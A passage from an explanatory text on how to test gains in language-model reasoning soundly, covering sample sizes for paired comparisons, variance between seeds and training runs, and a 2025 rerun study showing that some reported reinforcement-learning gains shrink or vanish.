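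To detect the five-point difference in the example, the team gives both models the same problems. Suppose a pilot study suggests that only the new model will be right on 15% of them and only the old one on 10%. The difference in score is then +1 on 15% of problems, −1 on 10% and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.05, so

V = 0.15 + 0.10 − 0.05² = 0.2475

n = 7.85 × 0.2475 / 0.05² ≈ 777

The team needs about 780 problems. If each model got a different set, V would be 0.4675 and each set would need about 1,470 problems. The paired test also needs more problems if the models disagree more often. If the two shares were 20% and 15%, the difference would still be five points, but the test would need about 1,090 problems.

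Repeated attempts at each problem reduce the random part of V. In one of Miller's examples, going from one attempt to ten on 198 questions lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The 780 problems should be distinct, and reworded versions of a problem should count as one cluster. On one reading benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for clusters tripled the standard error.

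Even if two models are measured perfectly, the difference between them could come from chance in training rather than from the objective. Suppose the team trains five pairs of models with different random seeds, and objective N leads by 9, 2, 7, −1 and 8 points. The average lead is 5 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 10.3. If the variation comes from training, the team would need more training runs to narrow the interval, because more test problems would not help much.

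### Gains that shrink on rerunning

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested a range of open reasoning models under standard conditions. They found that scores on AIME 2024 could vary by up to 15 points when only the random seed changed. The competition has 30 problems, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its score by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten test runs on benchmarks this small, with prompts and settings suited to each model and enough room for long answers.

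Some published gains disappeared under these conditions. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs for three models trained with reinforcement learning and the models they started from.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting point) | 20.7% | 8.7% |
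| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% |

Open-RS1 was no better than its starting point, although the Open-RS developers had reported strong gains. DeepScaleR's gain held up on both competitions. LIMR gained 10 points on the 2024 problems but none on the 2025 ones, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the older benchmark. Another possibility is that the base model had seen the 2024 problems before reinforcement learning began. In either case, testing only on the 2024 problems would have been misleading.

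Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning gave more reliable gains than reinforcement learning. However, the models trained with supervised fine-tuning had learned from the reasoning of larger models, so the comparison involved more than a difference in objective. Their reruns tested finished models without repeating the training, so variation between training runs would add to the variation they measured.

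### What each test can and cannot show

| Test | Rival explanation | What a pass supports | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming and rewording | The model memorised familiar wording | Its answers do not depend on the wording that changed | Which features it uses instead |
| Reversed correlations | It relies on a spurious feature | It depends little on that feature | That it has no other shortcuts |
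| Unseen interventions in invented systems | It recalls facts about causes | It can apply causal rules to new cases | That its beliefs about the real world are right, or that it can discover causes |
| Changing internal variables | The information is present but unused | The variable affects the answer | That no other mechanism contributes |
| Repairs and damage on the model's own errors, with no hints | It changes answers indiscriminately, or someone revealed which were wrong | It repairs more answers than it spoils | That revision is worth the computation |
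| Voting at equal computation | Any extra computation would help as much | Revision is a better use of the tokens on these problems | That it would beat every other method or budget |
| Same base model, data and computation | Something other than the objective caused the gain | The objective made the difference in this set-up | That it would do so for other models or data |
| Enough problems and several training runs | Luck | The gain is larger than chance would readily explain | That the test measures the right ability |
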